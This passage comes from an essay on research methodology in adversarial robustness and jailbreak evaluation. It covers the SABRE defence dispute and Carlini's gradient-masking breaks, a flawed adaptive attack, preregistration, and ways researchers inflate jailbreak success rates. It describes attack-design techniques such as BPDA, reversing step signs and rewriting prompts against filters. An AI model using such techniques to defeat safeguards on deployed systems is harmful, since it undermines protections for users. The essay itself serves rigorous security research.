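Here $A^{*}(D)$ is the true robust accuracy against the strongest permitted attack, and $g(D,a)$, which is never negative, is the share of inputs that a stronger attack would have broken but $a$ did not. A revision can raise the measured accuracy by improving the defence or by making the attack less suited to it. Masking gradients does the latter, and designers who keep whichever change scores best may select for it unknowingly. New test pictures don't solve this, since the same attack would fail on them for the same reason. Adding more of them would make the measurement more precise but would not remove the error $g(D,a)$.

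To design a new attack, the team has to work out how the revision affects the search for adversarial examples. If the revision added a rounding step, for instance, the attack may need BPDA's smooth approximation of that step. The team can check the new attack by removing the added step from the defence. The new attack should then do about as well as the old one did on the old version. If it does much worse, its failure against the revised defence could come from a mistake in the attack.

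Repeated revision creates a further difficulty if the team stops as soon as an attack fails. Suppose an attacker could break every version of a defence, and the designers find the weakness in each version with a probability of 80%. Their test is fairly good, since it wrongly passes only one version in five. But if they are prepared to make up to five versions, the chance that at least one passes is

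$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

The designers would then publish that version with a description of the careful attack that failed to break it. Readers would see one good test, but they couldn't tell from the final code how many earlier versions had failed. The 80% is invented, and real attempts are not independent because designers learn from each failure, but the direction of the bias doesn't depend on the exact number. The incentives Carlini describes make the situation worse, because a team that stops after breaking its own defence has little to publish.

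An independent team can reduce the bias by attacking the final version, especially if it has no stake in the defence. The designers should also report how many versions they tried and what broke the earlier ones. Readers need to know which version each attack was designed for, which isn't always obvious with a defence like SABRE, whose code has four versions.

### Why late changes cost an attacker less

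An attacker can revise the method as often as necessary and still prove that an adversarial example exists, because anyone can check the example. For instance, Carlini and Wagner's first attack on a detector mostly failed, but that casts no doubt on the adversarial examples they found after revising the attack. Scoring each picture by the most successful of several attacks, as AutoAttack does, doesn't exaggerate a model's weakness either, since the model misclassifies every picture counted as a failure.

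A claim that an attack exists holds only if the threat model and success criterion stay the same. An attacker who succeeds only after raising the stated limit has not refuted the defender's claim. With language models, a person should also read the replies before anyone claims the model has a weakness, because the judge's false alarms can look like successful attacks.

Late changes do much more harm when the attacker reports a success rate. Suppose a team writes 20 versions of a jailbreak prompt, each with a true success rate of 50%, tries them all on the same 100 requests and publishes the best. If the versions' results are independent, the team will report about 59%, and another team that tries the published prompt on other requests will get about 50%. The first team could instead count a request as a success if any of the 20 versions works, but it should then report that it made 20 attempts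 per request.

A team can also distort the rate by changing which requests count. If a jailbreak succeeds on 60 of 100 requests and the team afterwards removes 20 of the failures as unclear, the rate rises to 75% even though the attack hasn't changed. Some of the 20 may be unclear, but the team should then apply the same rule to the 60 successes, preferably through someone who doesn't know which requests succeeded. Changing the judge, or the text it reads, can have a larger effect. Hong and colleagues report two rates for the same replies, 3% and 83%, so a researcher who chose between them after seeing both could report either a low or a high level of danger.

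For this reason, changing the research question late may undermine some of a paper's claims but not others. "We found inputs that break this defence" remains true if the inputs work. The claim "Our attack succeeds on 75% of requests, compared with 60% for the previous best" is supported only if the team fixed the prompts, requests, judge and number of attempts for both methods before seeing the results.

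### What a revision can gain

Researchers who never changed their questions would miss important discoveries. Lipton and Steinhardt argue that studies probing how neural networks behave can be valuable even without a new algorithm, and they cite the discovery of adversarial examples as evidence. Gelman and Loken consider it completely reasonable for good scientists to refine their hypotheses in light of the data, but they object to treating the resulting significance test as if the researchers had chosen it beforehand.

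In adversarial research, a revision can also correct a badly posed question. A team may find that its threat model allows changes no real attacker could make, or that its judge counts harmless answers as successes. Keeping to the original plan would then give a precise but useless answer. A failed defence can be just as informative as a successful one if the team asks why it failed, since the cause may affect other defences built on the same idea. Athalye and colleagues' work on obfuscated gradients was useful to later researchers largely because it explained a shared weakness instead of only listing broken defences.

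How much work it takes to change the research question depends on what the team saved. If it saved every reply, it can apply a corrected judge to all of them without running the model again. If it saved all 200 prompts, it needs 120 more runs to compare model B with model A fairly. A team that found its new hypothesis in those results can test it on 200 new prompts, which takes 400 runs for two models. For many jailbreak experiments, this takes little effort compared with inventing the attack. It takes much more if a defence needs weeks of training, and more still if each revision also requires an expert to design a new attack.

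## The SABRE defence: four versions of the code for one published result

The SABRE defence had several of the problems described so far. *Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) proposed cleaning an input before it reaches the classifier. A filter separates the input into coarse and fine patterns and suppresses what looks like adversarial noise, and a neural network then reconstructs the input. Diallo and Patras presented SABRE at IEEE S&P as a defence against white-box attackers.

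Most of what is publicly known about SABRE's code comes from its main critic, Nicholas Carlini, who by his own count had already broken more than 30 published defences. He wrote a technical paper, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), and a more personal blog post, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024). His account is one-sided and exasperated in tone, but he printed his first two changes to the code in full, so anyone with the same files could repeat them.

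### Numbers that could not be right

Carlini became suspicious before he ran anything, because the SABRE paper showed high accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits against an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such an attacker can turn every picture the same grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing, which gives an accuracy of about 10%. Carlini's post put the published accuracy at over 60%, and his paper quotes a GPT-4 estimate of about 92.66%, both far above what is possible.

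The paper also reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack. Diallo and Patras explained that SABRE removes noise from its inputs, which makes the classifier more accurate. That might explain the measurement, but it can't justify the 94%, because an attacker can leave a picture unaltered. As Carlini pointed out, doing nothing would then have been a stronger attack than the ones in the paper. If SABRE classifies 83% of unaltered pictures correctly, its robust accuracy is at most 83%.

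Carlini's post describes a similar case, a defence from the previous year's IEEE S&P. Its designers reported that an attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to 2.5 succeeded only about 30% of the time. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so a limit of 1 is already enough to replace any picture with any other.

### Four versions, four small changes

These numbers told a careful reader that the evaluation was wrong, but not why. For that, Carlini needed the code. Each time he broke a version, Diallo and Patras supplied another:

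| Version | What was different | What Carlini changed | Robust accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original release | Removed a BPDA wrapper | 0% |
| 2 | Added a rounding step | Put a BPDA wrapper around the rounding | Below "baseline levels" |
| 3 | About 300 lines of changes and a new pretrained model | Disabled one line during the attack | 0% |
| 4 | Removed the rounding | Reversed the sign of the attack's step size | 4% |

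In version 1, the evaluation code wrapped SABRE's whole cleaning procedure in BPDA, although the procedure's real gradients were usable. The wrapper replaced them with poor approximations, so the test itself caused gradient masking. When Carlini deleted the wrapper, the same attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

BPDA affects only the backward pass, so deleting the wrapper did not change how SABRE classified any picture. Carlini's edits changed how the attack searched, which means that "changing one line breaks the defence" does not describe sabotage.

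### A rounding step that the paper did not describe

Diallo and Patras replied that their first release had been incomplete, and published version 2. This version rounded the colour values of the input, a step their paper does not mention. They told Carlini that the omitted details were not fundamental to the method and that a conference paper has limited space.

The new code chose the number of decimal places $d$ from a limit ε that the user set in the defence:

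$$d = \max\left(\min\left(-\lfloor \log_{10}(1.25\,\varepsilon)\rfloor - 1,\; 1\right),\; 0\right)$$

The brackets $\lfloor\;\rfloor$ round down to a whole number. With the usual limits, the formula makes the step behave very differently on the two image collections.

On MNIST, the usual limit ε is 0.3, so 1.25ε is 0.375. Its logarithm is about −0.43, which rounds down to −1, so $d$ is 0. The code therefore rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. If an attacker raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, rounding returns it to 0, and a white pixel lowered to 0.7 returns to 1. Since most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, rounding alone would block much of the attack. A high score on MNIST would therefore be weak evidence that SABRE's filter and reconstruction work, unless the team also tested a network with only rounding.

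On CIFAR-10, at 8/255, the same formula means rounding to one decimal place. A colour value of 0.24 rounds to 0.2, but the attacker can raise it to 0.271, which rounds to 0.3. The classifier then receives a change of 0.1, more than three times the attacker's limit. If colour values were spread evenly, about 63% of them would be close enough to a rounding boundary for this to work. So rounding may help the attacker on CIFAR-10, and a result for this version on MNIST can't be assumed to hold there.

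The defence also changes with the setting ε. The code skips rounding when ε is 0, rounds to tenths when ε is above 0 but below 0.08, and rounds to whole numbers when ε is 0.08 or more. If an evaluator sets ε to match each attack, a graph of accuracy against attack strength combines results from three different defences. A real defender doesn't know the attacker's limit and has to choose one value of ε in advance, so the paper would have to state which value the experiments used.

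The rounding step, unlike the rest of SABRE, needed BPDA, but this time the evaluation code omitted it. When Carlini added BPDA, accuracy fell again.

### Six weeks without code

Carlini sent Diallo and Patras this attack about six weeks before he published. They replied that version 2 was also incomplete and needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10. By his account, he emailed them six times asking for the code or a description of the adjustment, then asked the conference's programme chairs for help, but received neither the code nor a description. He published on 6 May, two weeks before the conference.

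During those weeks nobody outside the team could test the claim that a working version of SABRE existed. The paper had already been accepted and its experiments were, in principle, finished, so the code that produced the published numbers should have existed. Six weeks is not long, however, for a small academic team to prepare research code for release.

Version 3, released in late May, changed about 300 lines and came with a new pretrained model. A trained model usually helps a critic, but a critic cannot use a new one to check how the original performed. Carlini disabled one line of the code during the attack, and accuracy fell to 0% again.

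Version 4 removed the rounding that had been the response to Carlini's first attack. When he ran it, he did not get the paper's reported accuracy of 93%. He then reversed the sign of the attack's step size, and accuracy fell to 4%. This reversal should have raised accuracy, so the drop indicates that the gradients in the evaluation were pointing the wrong way. Reversing the sign takes one extra character of code and would be an easy addition to the usual sanity checks.

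Carlini also revised his own paper, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, on 27 May and 1 July, according to its submission record. The abstract of the July version still lists three breaks, although the paper describes four. But each version has a date and a number, so readers can tell which one a quotation comes from.

### Correcting an error or testing a new defence

Diallo and Patras described the rounding as missing from the release, while Carlini described it as a new component. Which description is right depends on whether the program that produced the published numbers rounded its inputs.

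If the published experiments used the rounding, version 2 corrected the released code, and the published results would still apply to it. The paper would also need a correction, because nobody could have rebuilt SABRE from its description. If the experiments didn't use the rounding, version 2 was a new defence with no published results, and the defence in the paper had a robust accuracy of 0% under Carlini's attack. Any claim for version 2 would then have needed a new evaluation, with an attack designed for the rounding.

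Carlini argued that the paper should have described the rounding if SABRE needs it to be secure, and that if the rounding is a minor detail, SABRE should withstand attack without it, which it did not. His argument is sound whatever the original program did, and lack of space is a weak justification for omitting a step that fits in one sentence. But the argument doesn't establish that Diallo and Patras invented the rounding after the first attack. Researchers often accidentally remove something when they tidy code for release, and Carlini himself writes that released code is allowed to have bugs.

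The later versions are harder to explain as corrections to the release. Version 2 added rounding and version 4 removed it, so they cannot both match the published experiment. Version 4 did not reproduce the published figure either.

Diallo and Patras replied to the criticism, and Carlini printed their reply in his paper. They had seen an advance copy of only part of the paper, so their reply does not address his attacks on versions 3 and 4. They do not seem to have made any later public reply or correction.

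### What a version tag and a change log would have settled

Carlini holds that research code should match the experiments the researchers ran. Published code should therefore stay as it was, including its mistakes. With ordinary software, people should use the newest version, but someone who downloads SABRE's code to check a number in the paper needs the version that produced that number, even if a better one has replaced it. If the team overwrites that version, the repository will contain code for a different experiment from the one in the paper.

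In Git, the system most researchers use to store successive versions of code, a tag is a name, meant to be permanent, for one exact state of the files. If Diallo and Patras had tagged the state they used for the final experiments and printed the tag in the paper, Carlini could have opened that state and looked for the rounding. Diallo and Patras could then have published repairs under new tags without changing the original.

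A repository's owners can move or delete a tag and set the dates that Git records, so a tag created after a dispute begins proves little. A copy of the code deposited in an independent archive when the authors submit the paper is better evidence. It should include the trained model and the saved results, because changing the weights changes the defence even if the code stays the same.

Carlini's printed edits partly identify the code he attacked. Git puts a short fingerprint of the old file at the top of each edit, b8ae9f8 for version 1 and 319aebd for version 2. Anyone with a copy of that file can check whether it is the one he attacked. The fingerprints cover only that file, not the model's weights or the rest of the program.

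A change log explains why the files changed, which a tag does not show. For SABRE, a useful entry for version 2 would have included the date, the fact that the code now rounded its inputs and whether the original experiments had done so. It would also have listed the results that the team had rerun, separately for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Writing such an entry takes a few minutes and makes the authors decide whether they are correcting the record of an old experiment or starting a new one.

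### When the critic's code is wrong

Critics make the same kinds of mistake, and Carlini was involved in one later that year. With Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić and Florian Tramèr, he reported an attack that reduced another defence's accuracy almost to zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025), by one of the defence's designers, showed that the attack had violated its own constraints.

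The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and limited the change in each colour value to 8/255 per round, but it measured that change from the previous round's result instead of from the original picture. A colour value of 80 on the 0–255 scale could therefore rise to 88, then 96, and reach 240 after 20 rounds. When Fort reran the code, the largest change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four.

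Fort had first written his own version of the attack and got inconsistent results. He found the reason when he examined the attackers' code, which was in a private repository. Zhang agreed with him by email on 10 December 2024, and Tramèr apologised publicly two days later. The dispute over the error was short because both sides were looking at the same code and agreed on the limit it was supposed to stay within.

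The strength of the defence remains unsettled. With the limit enforced, Fort measured over 20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. He calls the figure preliminary, and it comes from a much stronger model than the one in the public demonstration used for the original attack. The difference between "near zero" and "over 20%" therefore combines the effects of the attackers' error and the change of model, and doesn't show how large either effect is.

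In both disputes the researchers had to sort out the facts among themselves. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) want machine-learning conferences to create a reviewed track for refutations and critiques. They complain that these conferences have no official way to attach a correction to a paper, so a flawed paper keeps the authority of peer review while its critics publish unreviewed blog posts that may be unfair. The proposal doesn't cover IEEE S&P, which is a security conference, but Carlini's criticism of SABRE was also published without peer review. Under the proposed system, researchers whose paper is criticised could take part in the review. Diallo and Patras would then have had a chance to answer all four attacks, and independent reviewers could have asked them which version produced the 93%.

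## Preregistration, disclosure and the case for exploratory work

Outsiders could not settle the SABRE dispute because they did not know whether the published experiments had used the rounding step. Similarly, readers often do not know whether researchers chose their question before or after running the experiments. To preregister a study, researchers write down their questions, methods and planned analyses before the experiment and deposit the document with an independent service that time-stamps it. Readers can later compare it with the paper to see which analyses the researchers had planned.

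Preregistration comes from medicine. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, writes that ClinicalTrials.gov, a register of medical trials, opened in 2000 and now has over half a million entries. Psychologists and economists adopted the practice after finding that many of their published results could not be replicated. In a large 2015 project that repeated psychology studies, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did.

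In a registered report, peer reviewers judge the plan before any results exist, and the journal normally commits to publishing the results whatever they are. A team that has only preregistered a study can still choose not to publish a disappointing result. Hofman and colleagues point out that registered reports are harder to organise, because somebody has to find qualified reviewers, while preregistration needs only a third party willing to timestamp the plan.

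Neither preregistration nor disclosure fixes a badly designed experiment. If a team preregisters a weak attack, the robust accuracy it measures will be just as misleading as without preregistration.

### What an amendment can still protect

Researchers rarely carry out a plan exactly as written. The damage from a change depends mainly on what they had seen when they made it:

| When the team changes the plan | What the plan still protects |
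|---|---|
| Before collecting any data | Everything, if the team deposits the new version and keeps the old one |
| During collection, without having seen any results | The planned test, if every condition gets the same change |
| During collection, after seeing some results | A new test on data collected afterwards and analysed separately |
| After seeing all the results | The original analysis only; the new one is exploratory |

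If a provider withdraws the judge model's snapshot when a team has collected half its replies and scored none of them, the team can pick another judge and apply it to all the replies. The planned test is still sound because no result influenced the choice.

Testing results partway through a study as well as at the end raises the chance of a false alarm unless the team adjusts its threshold. If a filter has no effect and a team tests for one halfway through and again at the end, each time at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of a false alarm is about 8%. A team that plans both tests in advance can keep the total at 5% by using a threshold of 2.9% each time.

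A plan can also specify how the team will respond to early results. In Vaccaro's example, the researchers will give the model 500 more tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and use harder questions if it is above 90%. A team testing a defence against adversarial attacks could commit to repairing its attack before measuring the defence if the attack does not always succeed with no limit on how much it can change the input.

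### Two workshops at NeurIPS

After a small trial in computer vision in 2019, NeurIPS held preregistration workshops in December 2020 and December 2021. In *The pre-registration workshop*, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, who organised the 2021 workshop, complained that machine-learning researchers get credit for beating the best previous score and therefore leave out negative results, which other groups then waste time finding again. Their version of preregistration was closer to a registered report. Authors submitted a paper without results and ran the experiments after reviewers had accepted it on its arguments and experimental design.

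According to *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, the 2021 call for papers, authors could later submit their results to the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR). Reviewers would then check that the authors had made a good-faith attempt at the planned experiments. PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* contains 23 results papers, two of them on adversarial robustness. The computer-science bibliography dblp also lists a volume for 2021, but no later edition.

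Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) have also debated preregistration. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer proposed it for their field in *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021). Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux replied in 2023 with a dialogue that gives both sides, including the worry that preregistration would push researchers towards confirmatory work.

### Two preregistered studies of robustness

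*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Simulated Cerebellum* (Liu, Li and Chen, 2020) is one of the two adversarial papers. Liu and colleagues predicted that three features of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that learns movements, would make a neural network more robust: a very wide layer of neurons, sparse connections, and a lasting weakening of some synapses, which they imitated by subtracting a running average. Their plan fixed the data, the limits on the attacker, two attacks (FGSM and forty-step PGD) and two random seeds. It also included several of the sanity checks from the 2019 guidelines.

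They reported a negative result. On MNIST's handwritten digits, PGD left these accuracies:

| Network | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image classifier | 48.2% | 0.0% |
| Cerebellum model without sparse connections or weakening | 14.8% | 1.2% |
| Full cerebellum model | 55.8% | 4.9% |

Liu and colleagues' conclusion fits the right-hand column better than the left, where the added features raised accuracy by 41 points. In their list of departures from the plan, they said they had skipped the checks for gradient masking because they had found no considerable improvement. Skipping them is reasonable at ε = 0.3, since a better attack could only lower the 4.9%. At ε = 0.1, the checks could have helped show whether the gain was real.

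They also seem to have overlooked a change when listing their departures from the plan. The plan gives PGD a step size of 0.01, but the appendix gives 0.1. Readers can spot this discrepancy only because the plan is public. It may be a misprint, and the plan did allow them to tune the attack. But if they also used 0.1 on CIFAR-10, where their limits were 2/255 and 8/255, every step would have pushed each colour value to the edge of its permitted range, and the attack could not have tried anything in between.

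The plan was most useful when a result was surprising. Liu and colleagues reran some experiments with single images instead of batches of 50, and the full model kept 95.2% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.1. They reported this in an appendix, said that it went beyond the protocol, and suspected that the attack's settings were wrong for single images. They were probably right, because the single-step FGSM attack reduced accuracy to 89.0%, and they had written in their plan that a multi-step attack such as PGD should always do better than a single-step one. A team without a plan might have been tempted to present the 95.2% as the robust accuracy of a brain-inspired defence.

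The other paper shows that a plan can constrain researchers only loosely. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied whether adversarial training protects some classes of image less than others. They wrote the plan after preliminary results had already shown that it does, with cats faring worst in CIFAR-10, and the plan let them adapt their remedies depending on performance. To their credit, they reported that one remedy failed. Another raised robust accuracy for cats by about 7 points but lowered overall robust accuracy from 48.8% to 40.2%. The plan called for an adversarially trained network on each of several data sets, but the paper reports results for such networks only on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and does not list changes to the plan.

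### A plan in two parts

People who build models can't specify everything at the start, so Hofman and colleagues split their template in two. Researchers fill in the first part before training, stating the research question, the outcome to predict, the input variables, the training and test data, any filtering, the measure of success and the baselines. They may look at the data beforehand, for example to find missing values, but not at how the inputs relate to the outcome. They fill in the second part after choosing a model and before testing it, reporting how they trained the model, whether they have already used the test data, what further analyses they intend and what has changed since the first part.

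Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use the template in separate 90-minute video sessions. Each student had to use a 2016 survey to predict depression among American school pupils, choosing from 12 possible outcomes and 24 possible inputs. Beforehand, they received the data with the outcomes shuffled, so they could study each variable without learning which ones were related.

Several students had to be reminded to commit to one option. One of them considered registering two versions of the problem, and would then have needed a rule for choosing which to report. Another decided during training that a different way of filling in missing answers would work better, but kept to the plan. At the end, the interviewers asked what the students would do if the test accuracy was lower than expected. Three said they would keep to the plan. The other three described going back to the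 test data, and two thought they should be able to keep updating the plan.

Five of the six participants saw benefits in the template, and Hofman and colleagues believe that several might have produced biased estimates without it. But the study had no comparison group, and interviewers were there to remind participants of the rules, so researchers working alone might follow the template much less strictly.

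The two-part plan would suit research on defences. The first part could fix the threat model, the test inputs and the success criterion. The team would then build and freeze the defence, and use the second part to describe the attack designed against it. Hofman and colleagues suggest saving the dated forms in the project's code repository. As with code, a copy in an outside archive would be better evidence of the dates.

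### Vaccaro's proposal for experiments with agents

Vaccaro's paper, published at ICML 2026, is about experiments in which AI agents take the place of human participants, for example in economic games or moral dilemmas. It does not deal with attacks and defences, but researchers who test jailbreaks make many of the same choices. Vaccaro lists 31 of them in seven groups:

| Group | Some of Vaccaro's examples | A jailbreak equivalent |
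|---|---|---|
| Agent selection | Model family, version, temperature, token limits | Picking the target model after seeing which one gives way |
| Scaffolding | Memory, tools, system messages | Dropping a system prompt that blocks the attack |
| Prompts | Wording, examples, order of instructions | Rewriting the attack until it works |
| Design | Tasks, test items, number of samples | Removing requests on which the attack failed |
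| Response processing | Parsing, refusals, retries | Changing the judge or the text it reads |
| Analysis | Outcome measure, averaging, exclusions | Switching from one attempt to the best of many |
| Reporting | Omitted models, hidden pilot studies | Publishing only the best of several attacks |

Any of these choices can be harmless if the researcher makes it before seeing results. Vaccaro is concerned about researchers who redesign the experiment in response to the results. With an agent, a redesign takes seconds and costs pennies, and it leaves no trace in the paper.

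To show how much researchers' choices matter, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. The experiment had 2,430 versions, combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and the answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers. Some versions showed no anchoring, some showed the reverse, and others showed more than people usually do.

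The spread probably overstates how far an honest researcher could stray. Most would average over the five questions instead of reporting one, and some of the variation must come from real differences between models. Vaccaro presents the experiment only as an illustration, but it does show that a researcher could choose three models that agree and describe the result as robust.

Researchers using Vaccaro's template must give the exact model version, every setting and the full text of the prompts. They must also name the main outcome and the test, describe any model that will judge replies, and explain how they will handle refusals. If they plan to compare several models or prompts, they must list them all beforehand and report them all afterwards. They also state how many prompts and models they tried in pilot work and confirm that data collection has not begun. They may depart from the plan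 if they disclose and justify the change.

### The case for exploring first

In *Position: Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning*, Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) argue that most experiments in the field are exploratory but that researchers present them as confirmatory. In a typical paper, researchers improve a new method by trying variants, then report a test in which it beats older methods. Herrmann and colleagues say that the earlier trials largely invalidate that test. They propose calling such work exploratory and respecting it as such, including studies that don't improve performance but explain why a method fails.

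This argument is stronger for attack research. Carlini and Wagner had to revise an attack that mostly failed, and Tramèr and colleagues could hardly have planned their attacks before reading each defence's code. A researcher who chooses an attack in advance and refuses to change it is testing the defence in the same way that has misled many designers.

Critics also say that preregistration adds little when experiments are cheap. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, economists who use language models as simulated participants and see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. If anyone can rerun a jailbreak on new requests, others will soon find out that a result was lucky. A team can also run the whole experiment, keep the version that worked and then register a "plan" for it. The time stamp would be genuine, but it would show only that the plan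 came before the paper.

Vaccaro replies that when experiments need little computation, researchers can more easily search for a favourable version, and that published code lets others rerun only that version. Vaccaro is right about reruns on the same requests. A rerun on new requests would expose much of the luck, but somebody has to write them and be willing to spend time on another team's result. Some reruns also need a lot of computation, as with the attack that broke k-Winners Take All.

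The objection that researchers could write their plans after running the experiments is harder to answer. Because Vaccaro's questions ask about pilot work, researchers who wanted to hide it would have to lie instead of just leaving it out. That may deter some people, but nobody can check the answers without complete records of the runs.

Herrmann and colleagues want researchers to keep testing hypotheses. They also ask for more studies that compare existing methods neutrally, run by people who know all the methods about equally well and follow a design they fixed beforehand. They regard exploratory and confirmatory research as two ends of a scale, and a single project can move along it.

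### How much evidence there is

There is very little direct evidence that preregistration improves machine-learning results. Most of it comes from six students, with no comparison group, and from the papers of two workshops in which the authors chose to take part. It shows that researchers can carry out a preregistered plan and publish a negative result, but not that preregistered findings hold up more often than others.

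The rest of the evidence comes from other fields. Vaccaro, citing research from psychology, writes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Less selective reporting would produce this pattern, but as Hofman and colleagues acknowledge, careful researchers may also be more likely to preregister. The benefit may carry over to jailbreak studies, whose samples are often as small as those in psychology, but it may barely apply to tests on thousands of pictures.

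The argument for a fresh test is better supported, because it follows from arithmetic and because the experiment by Dwork and colleagues showed the problem in machine learning.

### Disclose the changes, then confirm on fresh data

Researchers can explore freely and still end with a sound test if they keep the original question on record, note the date and reason for each change and the runs they had made by then, and confirm the final claim on data they have not used. If they have changed a defence, they also need to test it against a new attack.

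Here is what such a log might look like for an invented study of a filter that is meant to block jailbreaks:

| Date | Decision | Reason | Already run or seen | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Ask whether the filter lowers the attack success rate on 200 requests, with one reply each | Original question | A pilot with 30 other requests and six versions of the attack | Leave the pilot out of the results |
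| 9 March | Replace the judge | The provider withdrew its snapshot | 80 replies, none of them scored | Score all replies with the new judge; the planned test stands |
| 20 March | Ask whether the filter stops attacks in French | Successes fell from 104 to 98 overall, but from 12 to 4 on the 20 French requests | All 400 runs | Report the original result; label the French one exploratory |
| 27 March | Make the filter translate requests into English first | To improve its handling of French | The 400 runs and 50 trial runs | The earlier results describe the old filter |
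| 3 April | Test the new filter on 200 new French requests | To confirm the claim | No runs on the new requests | Freeze the filter; have a colleague design an attack on the translation step |

Each log entry takes a few minutes, and the last test takes 400 runs, half with the filter and half without. The colleague might look for French sentences that sound harmless once the filter has translated them. The team should let the colleague develop the attack on other requests, then finalize it before running it on the 200 new ones.

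Suppose the attack succeeds on 60% of these requests without the filter and on 45% with it. If we treat the two sets of runs as independent, the margin of error for the difference is about 10 points, so the filter probably helps against this attack. It helps much less than it seemed to in the exploratory runs, where the rate on 20 requests fell from 60% to 20%. Without the log, a reader would not know that the claim about French began as one of several possible patterns in an experiment that had otherwise found almost nothing.

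The plan for the last test should set a minimum for what the attacker will try, not a maximum. If the colleague thinks of a stronger attack afterwards, the team should run it too and count a request as broken if either attack works. This cannot make the filter look better. To compare its filter with a rival's, the team should test both against attackers with the same time, skill and number of attempts, because extra attacks on only one filter would make the other look better.
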